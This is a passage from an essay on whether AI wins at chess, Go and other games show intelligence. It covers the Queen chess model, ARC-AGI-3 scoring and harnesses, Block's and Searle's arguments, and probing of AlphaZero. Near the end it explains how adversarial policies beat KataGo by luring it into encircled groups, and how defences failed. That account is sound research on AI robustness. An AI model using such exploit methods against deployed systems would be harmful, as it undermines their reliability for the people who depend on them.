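The 97.1% figure is for Queen, a language model that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton to play chess. Queen writes an explanation of each position in English and names a move. Its estimated rating is 2,697, close to the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. At first sight, it seems to have caught up with the best human players.

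Queen processes the board with a 240-million-parameter neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The text is written by SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with about three billion parameters. Layers added between the two let the language model use the chess network's internal representation of the position as it writes.

They first trained these connecting layers on questions with definite answers, such as which pieces can give check. Then they showed Queen several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, they ran seven rounds of training similar to AlphaZero's, but using explanations in words. Queen explained the positions that would follow from three promising moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Queen then trained on the merged explanation unless Stockfish rated its moves worse than before.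 Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

To find out how much the engine network mattered, the researchers removed it from an early version of Queen and described the board in words instead. The rating fell from 1,782 to 514. The 514 is not directly comparable with Queen's final rating of 2,697, because nobody trained a version without the network through all seven rounds. Generating the data for that was too expensive. The 514 is also an imprecise measure of skill, since the researchers gave the same rating to another model that had lost all 32 of its games.

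The version that kept the engine network but skipped the questions about the board also scored 514. On tactical puzzles it found an acceptable first move only 1.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the version without the network and 73.9% for the intact model. The network therefore did not help until the language model had learned to use it.

Queen also does more than repeat its engine network's choices, since it chose a different move 54% of the time in positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. But the network alone is rated 2,987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), so Queen is 290 points weaker than one of its own parts. Novaknown also notes that all 32 of Queen's rated games were against engines and that the rating scale was anchored to networks from the Leela family.

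Strong play did not bring equally good explanations either. On a five-point scale for the sound use of chess concepts, Queen scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although Queen's expected score in a match between them is 97% of the points. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Queen and suggest that invented ideas in one round of training could persist into the next.

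Queen is a language model in that it produces text, but much of its strength came from a chess-only network. Its rating is good evidence that engineers can connect a language model to a specialist program, but very little evidence of what SmolLM3 could do in law or medicine.

### Which system is playing when a model can use an engine?

The same problem arises with ordinary general-purpose models, because many of them can run software. A model with access to Stockfish could play superhuman chess today by passing each position to the engine and playing the move it returns. The model's chess rating would be 2,000 or 3,700 depending on whether the engine counts as part of it.

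Copying moves from Stockfish takes little skill. A child who could enter moves on a phone would get the same results without being a grandmaster. Winning this way shows that the model can use a tool, which is useful but isn't what chess was supposed to test.

A win would be more impressive if the model wrote the engine itself. It would have to program the legal moves, a way to evaluate positions and a search such as alpha-beta, then find and fix its own errors. Winning this way would still not show that the model can find good moves by its own reasoning, but it would be better evidence of broad ability than AlphaZero's victories are, because programming is useful for many other tasks. Ordinary programming tests could provide the same evidence.

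Human champions also depend on tools, so excluding tools might seem arbitrary. Tomašev and colleagues note that professionals increasingly prepare with engines at home, and that some games end before either player has left this preparation. A grandmaster who plays twenty such moves from memory is partly repeating what Stockfish found the week before. The objection is fair, but unlike a model that can consult Stockfish on every move, the grandmaster has to remember the analysis and play without the engine once the opponent deviates from it.

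A test of what people and models can work out unaided should deny engines to both. In Epoch's puzzles, the human players had to work without an engine, and the only tool described to the models was one for submitting an answer. The conditions were still not quite equal. In the current version, a model may produce up to a million tokens, or fragments of words, per puzzle, so it can write down every line of play it considers. The human players took a few minutes per puzzle.

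A test that compares what people and models can get done should let both use engines. In chess, such a test would be uninformative, because a person and a model both following Stockfish would play almost the same moves, and the speed of their computers might matter more than either player. A match in which only one side has an engine is equally uninformative. The 1997 match was in a sense like this, because Kasparov played alone against a team of engineers and their machine.

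## Learning an unfamiliar game

A chess rating measures how well someone plays, but not how much practice they needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a measure of intelligence has to take that practice into account. By that standard, we can infer little about AlphaZero's intelligence from its strength until we know what its developers had to put into it.

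### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns limited prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He considers skill alone a poor measure because developers can increase it as much as they like. They can write their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with the help of chess masters, or give it almost unlimited practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Either way, the program may be very skilled without being good at acquiring skills.

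The full definition uses a branch of mathematics that measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it. Leaving out those details, it comes to

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

"Difficulty" here means how far the test situations differ from the ones the system has practised. If a system can pass by repeating what it did in training, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. Prior knowledge and experience count only as far as they help with the task. The average covers a chosen range of tasks, so a system can be intelligent at board games and have no measurable intelligence at anything else.

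Suppose two players each start with prior knowledge of 10 and reach a skill of 60 at a game with a difficulty of 1. The first needs 20 units of experience and the second needs 590. The first scores 60/(10 + 20), or 2, and the second scores 60/(10 + 590), or 0.1. A tournament between them would end in a draw, although the first learns twenty times as efficiently.

Nobody can quantify the prior knowledge of a person or a large neural network, so researchers can't calculate this score for either. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test has to control. It is also only one proposed definition of intelligence, and others give more weight to what a system can do, however it learned.

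AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years, including quick games online, would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero had about 400 times as much practice.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, about 400 times as many as a professional plays in a lifetime. That ratio overstates how much practice it needed to match people, because it ended up far stronger than any professional and must have passed human level well before the end. But even if it had needed only one game in a hundred to become a master, that would be 440,000 games, four times the professional's lifetime total. The ratio also leaves out what people learn from books, coaches and other players' games, none of which AlphaZero had. If we counted hours instead of games, AlphaZero would have learned much faster than people do. Chollet's measure counts experience,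 on the grounds that new situations often provide little of it.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

To test for this kind of efficiency, researchers need tasks that neither the developers nor the system could have prepared for. Chollet's first attempt, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. In each of its small puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A harder version followed in 2025. Leading models now score high on both. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

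ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games, whose design is described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to sixteen colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until they act. Nobody tells them what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. The instructions to a model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

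One of the games resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover by trial and error which shape they control, where to take it and what happens when a guard is in the way. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping players, so the games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects still exist when covered and that some things pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. To keep luck from helping, the designers required that a million random actions solve no level after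 the first.

About 500 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a fee plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person gets everything right. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, or 42%. Everyone who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen people finished another. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

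### Scoring one level

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model may reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

(h/a)².

Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 actions. The median, 12, is the baseline. A model that takes 15 actions scores (12/15)², or 64%. With 24 actions it would score 25%, and with 120 only 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model earns very little by trying things until something works. A model that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level.

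ARC Prize revised this rule in April. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person, who took 10 actions in this example, so the model that took 15 would have scored only 44%. Each level's score was also capped at 100%. ARC Prize found that one fast player's lucky choice could set the standard for everyone else, and that one mediocre level could keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

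Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average across games.

A model also has to stop if it uses five times the baseline number of actions on any level. ARC Prize considers the effect of this limit negligible, because such a slow solution would score at most 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model that runs out of actions on the second level cannot play the rest of the game.

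Because of the squaring, scores fall faster than efficiency. A model that completed every level with 41% more actions than the baseline would score about 50%. momom2, a forum user who read the paper, objects that this penalizes anything below human level and makes the test informative mainly near the top. For example, a model that takes three times as many actions as people scores 11%, while one that takes 1.2 times as many scores 69%. The second model is two and a half times as efficient, but its score is more than six times as high.

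The objection is correct, and some of the steepness of the rise in scores during 2026 comes from the formula. But the formula can't account for most of the rise. A model that understood the games in March but played them at a third of human efficiency would have scored about 11%, and no model reached 1%.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. It lists scores separately for two kinds of harness (the software around a model).

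| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize does not name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its figures for the other two December models are adapter scores, so this one probably is too.

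ARC Prize reports that in a run at maximum effort with the adapter, which scored 98.6%, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't make the comparison easier.

The standard scores may also be better than they look. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and momom2 puts the figure between 40% and 80%. These estimates are rough, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on harder games, so it may well have done better than the average person in the study. People who see "62.7%" next to "humans: 100%" are likely to conclude that it did worse.

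### What the harness changes

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what GPT-6 Astra could remember, since its parameters were the same in both cases. In the standard harness, the reply a model writes with each action stays available on later turns, so the model can use it to leave notes. But the model loses the private reasoning that led to the action. A person in the same position would play a puzzle game with only a notebook to go on, forgetting every thought after each move.

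In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI investigated how the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, affected the score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model had to work out the game again on every turn because its earlier reasoning was gone. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model gradually lost track of what it had already tried.

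OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not retrain the model or give it any advice about the games.

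According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it uses the same settings for every company's official scores to keep the comparison fair. Part of the disagreement was about whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features of Anthropic's. If it did, the July scores of 7.8% and 30.2% partly reflect a difference between interfaces.

In September ARC Prize began to publish both kinds of score. The adapter in the table keeps a model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, even with its private reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With no private reasoning it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private puts more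 of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used the adapter. Without it, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol in two months.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. It is also a useful test of whether a model writes down the right information.

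With other harnesses, people may have done some of the work. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games. The underlying models had not changed, but the researchers devised the method. When a game scored below 80, they also ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better result.

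ARC Prize had already found that such gains may not carry over to other games. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation tested them on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Such handcrafted strategies count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula, while keeping a model's reasoning does not, because it adds no information about the games.

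GPT-6 Astra can now also produce some of this machinery itself. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no computer to program and not even a scratch pad, so the experiment doesn't compare them fairly with the model, but no engineer had to think of the model's strategy in advance.

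### Does this answer the objection about practice?

Some AI systems can now learn a game without the enormous amounts of practice that AlphaZero needs, so critics of the argument from games can no longer say, as they could until 2026, that machines in general need far more practice than people. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. It now reports that this is true of brute-force methods, but that the leading models show an almost binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

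This is much better evidence than the victories at chess, Go and poker that AI is smarter than people. But it comes from GPT-6 Astra and similar models, not from the programs that won those games.

ARC Prize does not think its test proves general intelligence. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Their mechanics and goals are also closed-ended, as in chess, though the player has to discover the rules. Some games have an undo key, and apart from choosing where to click, the player has only a handful of possible actions. The foundation adds that the real world is more complex and open-ended.

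Mike Knoop wrote after the September results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Results from 135 games of one kind can't show that a system meets that definition. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

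Prior knowledge is harder to account for. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience together, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. GPT-6 Astra had learned from a vast amount of text and code before it saw the first grid, and the human testers had lived for decades, many of them spending a good deal of time on video games. Limiting the games to core knowledge reduces what a player needs to know, but other knowledge can still help. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the model's prior knowledge and the testers'.

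Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. This makes memorising solutions nearly impossible, but it gives less protection against a developer who generates thousands of new games in the same format and trains a model to explore them well.

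The foundation's own competition shows that specialised preparation can produce a high score on ARC-AGI-3, much as it brought IBM success at chess. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.6%, using a system that can run offline. The contest used different games from those in the table, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness. Because a team can prepare specifically for the test, a high score is stronger evidence of broad learning ability when it comes from a system that also does many other things.

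Some critics point to cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. It also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. That last comparison is lopsided, because the price of using a model covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.

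Whether cost matters depends on the question. It would matter to an employer deciding whom to hire, and Chollet's foundation acknowledges that an intelligent system should save computing and time. But the foundation does not count them in its score, and a person who solved the same games at twenty times the hourly rate would not seem any less clever. The objection is also likely to weaken with time. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than in the standard harness and cost less to run.

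### A wider range of games and longer practice

All the games in ARC-AGI-3 use the same screen format and a few keys, and none of them use language. *AI GameStore* (2026), by Lance Ying and colleagues, proposes a much wider measure that covers all the games people have designed or could design for other people to enjoy. A machine with human-like general intelligence should be able to learn any of them about as well as a person with the same amount of practice.

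Nobody can test every such game, so the project samples them. Language models produce simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, and people check their work. In a first trial with 100 games, the best models scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of them. They had particular trouble when they needed to remember things, plan ahead or learn how the game's world worked. Those models came before GPT-6, so the gap may be much smaller now.

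Chess, Go and poker, the three games in premise 1, are a tiny part of the proposal's space of games, and researchers did not choose them at random, so they are a poor sample for estimating how a machine would do at the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 also gives every player just one attempt at each game. Epoch AI's EBR-Bench tests learning across playthroughs, which a single attempt can't measure. Someone who loses a game on Monday will often play it better on Friday because they retain what they learned. A general-purpose model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it keeps from Monday's game only what its harness saved. Such a model could match a person over twenty minutes but fall behind over a month. It could also pull ahead if its saved notes were more complete and reliable than human memory.

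## Whether winning shows understanding

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many commentators said that it did not understand chess and had only searched blindly through millions of move sequences. A win counts however the player finds its moves, but the method matters for premise 3 of the argument from games, which treats a win as evidence of other abilities, because some ways of winning require very few of them.

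In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a player called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move into the other game, waits for the second grandmaster's reply and plays it against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones always scores one point out of two. If both are rated 2,700, that is the expected score of a 2,700 player, and anyone who saw only the results would take Jones for a grandmaster. Block adds that, according to a colleague, the story is true.

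### A machine that stores every reply

In Block's main argument, the answers come from a table instead of a living expert. Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It could chat as sensibly as a person, yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Applied to chess, the argument runs as follows:

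1. A machine could store a good reply to every move in every possible game, and so play as well as any champion.
2. All it would do is find the current game in its table and print the next move, which takes no intelligence.
3. If the capacity to play well were enough for intelligence, this machine would be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to play well is not enough, and whether a player is intelligent depends partly on how the player produces the moves.

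Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The argument also doesn't imply that machines can't think. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, Block would count the resulting intelligence as the machine's own.

Nobody could build the conversation machine, because by Block's estimate there are roughly 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Under that definition, anything with the capacity would be intelligent, even a machine that the laws of physics rule out.

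According to Block, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested revising the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in searching. Block answers that this concedes the main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that human thinking may only postpone such an explosion, in which case people might not meet the new definition either.

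*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes the last step. It argues that we should judge the machine unintelligent by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The behaviour of a chess lookup table would also reveal its lack of intelligence if someone changed a rule, because its stored replies would no longer be reliable.

Block's argument works against the definition, but the argument from games treats winning as evidence, so it matters whether anyone could build the machine. If no physically possible machine could play whole games by looking up moves in a table, a program that wins whole games must be doing something else.

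### Endgame tables

Chess programs use real tables of this kind for endgames, and these give perfect play when seven or fewer pieces are left. The first complete set of seven-piece tables, finished in Moscow in 2012, includes a position in which one side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No person could find that sequence at the board, and much of it looks aimless even to grandmasters. The program plays it without judging any position, which supports Block's claim that a perfect player may have no intelligence.

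The tables also help to separate Block's two reasons for calling such a machine unintelligent. The first is that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers, as with Jones and the grandmasters. But nobody thought of those 549 moves; a computer produced them by working backwards from checkmate. Endgame tables have even corrected human experts, who long believed that a lone knight could often hold out against two bishops. Ken Thompson's tables showed in 1983 that the bishops usually win. Block allows for such cases in a footnote, where he explains that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and that it would be no cleverer if it had come into existence by accident.

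The seven-piece tables cover about 4.2 × 10^14 positions and take up roughly 18 terabytes compressed, over a hundred times as much as the six-piece tables. Tromp's estimate of the number of positions in all of chess is about 10^30 times larger. Even if each position's result could be stored in a single silicon atom, the full table would weigh about four times as much as the Earth's atmosphere.

Block suspected that programmers could get by with a much smaller table and a bag of tricks. That reasonably describes an older chess engine, which stores openings and endgame tables and uses search for everything in between. Chess has too many positions for a program to rely on storage alone, but that doesn't settle whether the methods it uses instead count as understanding.

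### The chess room and the aeroplane

John Searle argued that no program could produce understanding just by running. In his Scientific American version of the argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese symbols and follows a rule book for handing other symbols back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but the person has no idea what any of the symbols mean. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the narrow conclusion that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding.

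Searle applied the argument to chess in *The New York Review of Books* in 1999. In this version, the person in the room doesn't know how to play chess, and the symbols stand for positions. With a good enough rule book, the person wins, and people outside conclude that a strong player is in the room. But the person understands nothing about chess, so Searle argues that no computer can understand chess merely by running the same program.

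The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand chess even if the person does not. Searle answers that if the person memorised the rule book, there would be no larger system, and the person still would not understand chess.

Our intuitions about such a case are hard to trust because we tend to picture a small book. Working by hand at one position per minute, the person would need about 68,000 years to do what Deep Blue did in three minutes.

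The argument may also be weaker for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for "blue" refers to a colour in the world, and the rule book doesn't connect the two. The rules of chess, by contrast, define a bishop entirely by how it moves and captures, so a system that handled bishops correctly in every position would have little left to learn about what a bishop is.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent but thought that most people gave the wrong reason. He thought it was too narrow, since it could neither recognise a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. Its "blind" search did not show that it lacked intelligence, he argued, because any successful explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent.

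McDermott imagines that a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right idea seems to simply occur to them, and we call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it go through the list and would call it mechanical. McDermott writes that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He is willing to call the machine "a little bit" intelligent.

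Hofstadter had used the same image a year earlier to reach a different conclusion. He told The Spokesman-Review that he used to believe chess required thought, but now realised that a player can bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. McDermott likens thinking to flying, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping. We can't use the comparison to decide which of them is right, because each version assumes a view of what thinking is.

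In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett describes Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine that is very good at ignoring unpromising lines. He grants that Kasparov's search had a very different shape from Deep Blue's, but argues that calling it intuition only means that Kasparov could not tell how the good moves came to him. Dennett also claims that there is no evidence that the two methods were very different. That claim is too strong, because psychologists had found that strong players rely on remembered patterns and examine few positions. Those findings are still compatible with his view that brains work by mechanical steps.

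McDermott and Dennett reject the premise that a process can't be intelligent unless some of its steps are. Searle relies on a related premise, that if the person in the room doesn't understand chess, nothing else about the room can. Block needs neither premise. He thinks some machines built from simple steps could be intelligent if their processing were rich enough, although he admits he can't say exactly what this richness consists of. He and McDermott could therefore agree about the lookup table and still count a future chess program as intelligent.

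### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the inside of AlphaZero's network to test whether it had developed anything like human chess concepts. The network had trained only through self-play, so it could not have learned these concepts from human games.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in twenty main stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used these lists from up to 100,000 positions to fit probes. Each probe is a simple formula that weights the numbers and adds them up to predict one fact about a position, such as whether a player still had both bishops, whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move, or how Stockfish scored the position. They then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions.

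For many of the concepts, a probe did poorly on the board itself or on an untrained network, but much better on the trained network. Accuracy usually stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then climbed quickly. Within the trained network, it rose over roughly the first ten stages and then levelled off. So the network had learned to compute these features of the position without being told that they mattered.

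A network might contain information it never uses, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show correlation, not causation. A related experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to showing causation. The researchers shifted the network's internal numbers in the direction that represented a strategic concept, such as vacating a square for another piece. Moderate shifts could improve the network's moves in puzzles that called for the concept, especially when the researchers had identified the direction accurately.

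There are also signs that the network looks ahead before any search begins. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all twelve cases where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, White could capture the black queen. The network had apparently allowed for the capture, while Stockfish's formula had scored the board as it stood.

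In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found clearer evidence in the network of Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could often identify the player's move after next. When the researchers interfered with what the network had computed about that later move, the network became worse at choosing its immediate move.

These findings show that the networks are very different from Block's table, which contains moves but nothing about why they are good. The findings don't answer Searle's objection, because he would say that a number correlated with king safety is just another symbol.

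If AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack, people might be able to learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines that AlphaZero chose with the ones it rejected and looked for directions in its internal numbers that distinguished them. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and tested whether it was teachable by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and checking whether this version improved on new ones. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between grandmasters.

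Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
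| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles at first and 47% of the new ones they were given after studying AlphaZero's lines. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of the four new ones after studying.

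The grandmasters' results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but call the study only a proof of concept. If studying the solutions had made no difference, at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would still show improvement in about 1 in 18 studies. The study had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. But the scoring may also have missed some of what they learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

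### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

A program can learn a great deal about its game and still lose to a weak player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a weak player that beat KataGo nearly every time. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained their attacker only on games against fixed copies of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network while planning its moves. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

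Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo then lost most of its territory because a few of the attacker's stray stones were still in it. People would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. These losses seem to come from the scoring rules more than from a failure to understand Go, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker.

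The second attacker exposed a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded and captured it. With methods like this, the attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needed to surpass any human, the second attacker still won 72% of games.

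Yet the attacker loses even to amateur Go players. Under the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. But KataGo is far stronger than human professionals, who are stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker. No set of ratings can fit all of these results, because ratings place players in a single order from weakest to strongest.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on an online server, without computer help. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

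KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same encircling strategy.

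Self-play had not removed the weakness because KataGo's practice opponents played much as it did and rarely built such positions. As with the poker program Hyperborean, good results against ordinary opponents were little guide to how exploitable the program was. A careful amateur can see that the ring is in danger, so KataGo must have learned something different from what people learn about which stones are safe. What it learned worked in almost every position that strong players reach, but failed badly in a few positions outside their normal play.

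### Performance and competence

A program that makes strange mistakes may still understand something. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) warns against judging a system's competence (what it knows) too quickly from its performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

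Some mistakes do reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract alone doesn't explain why chimpanzees don't acquire language as people do.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to image-recognition programs, which can mistake a cat for a dog after tiny changes to the picture. People don't notice the changes, but the program receives every pixel exactly, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. When researchers made a program view images through a simulated retina, an attacker had to make larger changes to fool it, and the altered cats also looked like dogs to people who saw them briefly. This suggests that part of the apparent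 difference in understanding was a difference in eyesight. However, nine networks that could tell whether one shape was inside another did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could find no similar explanation for that failure.

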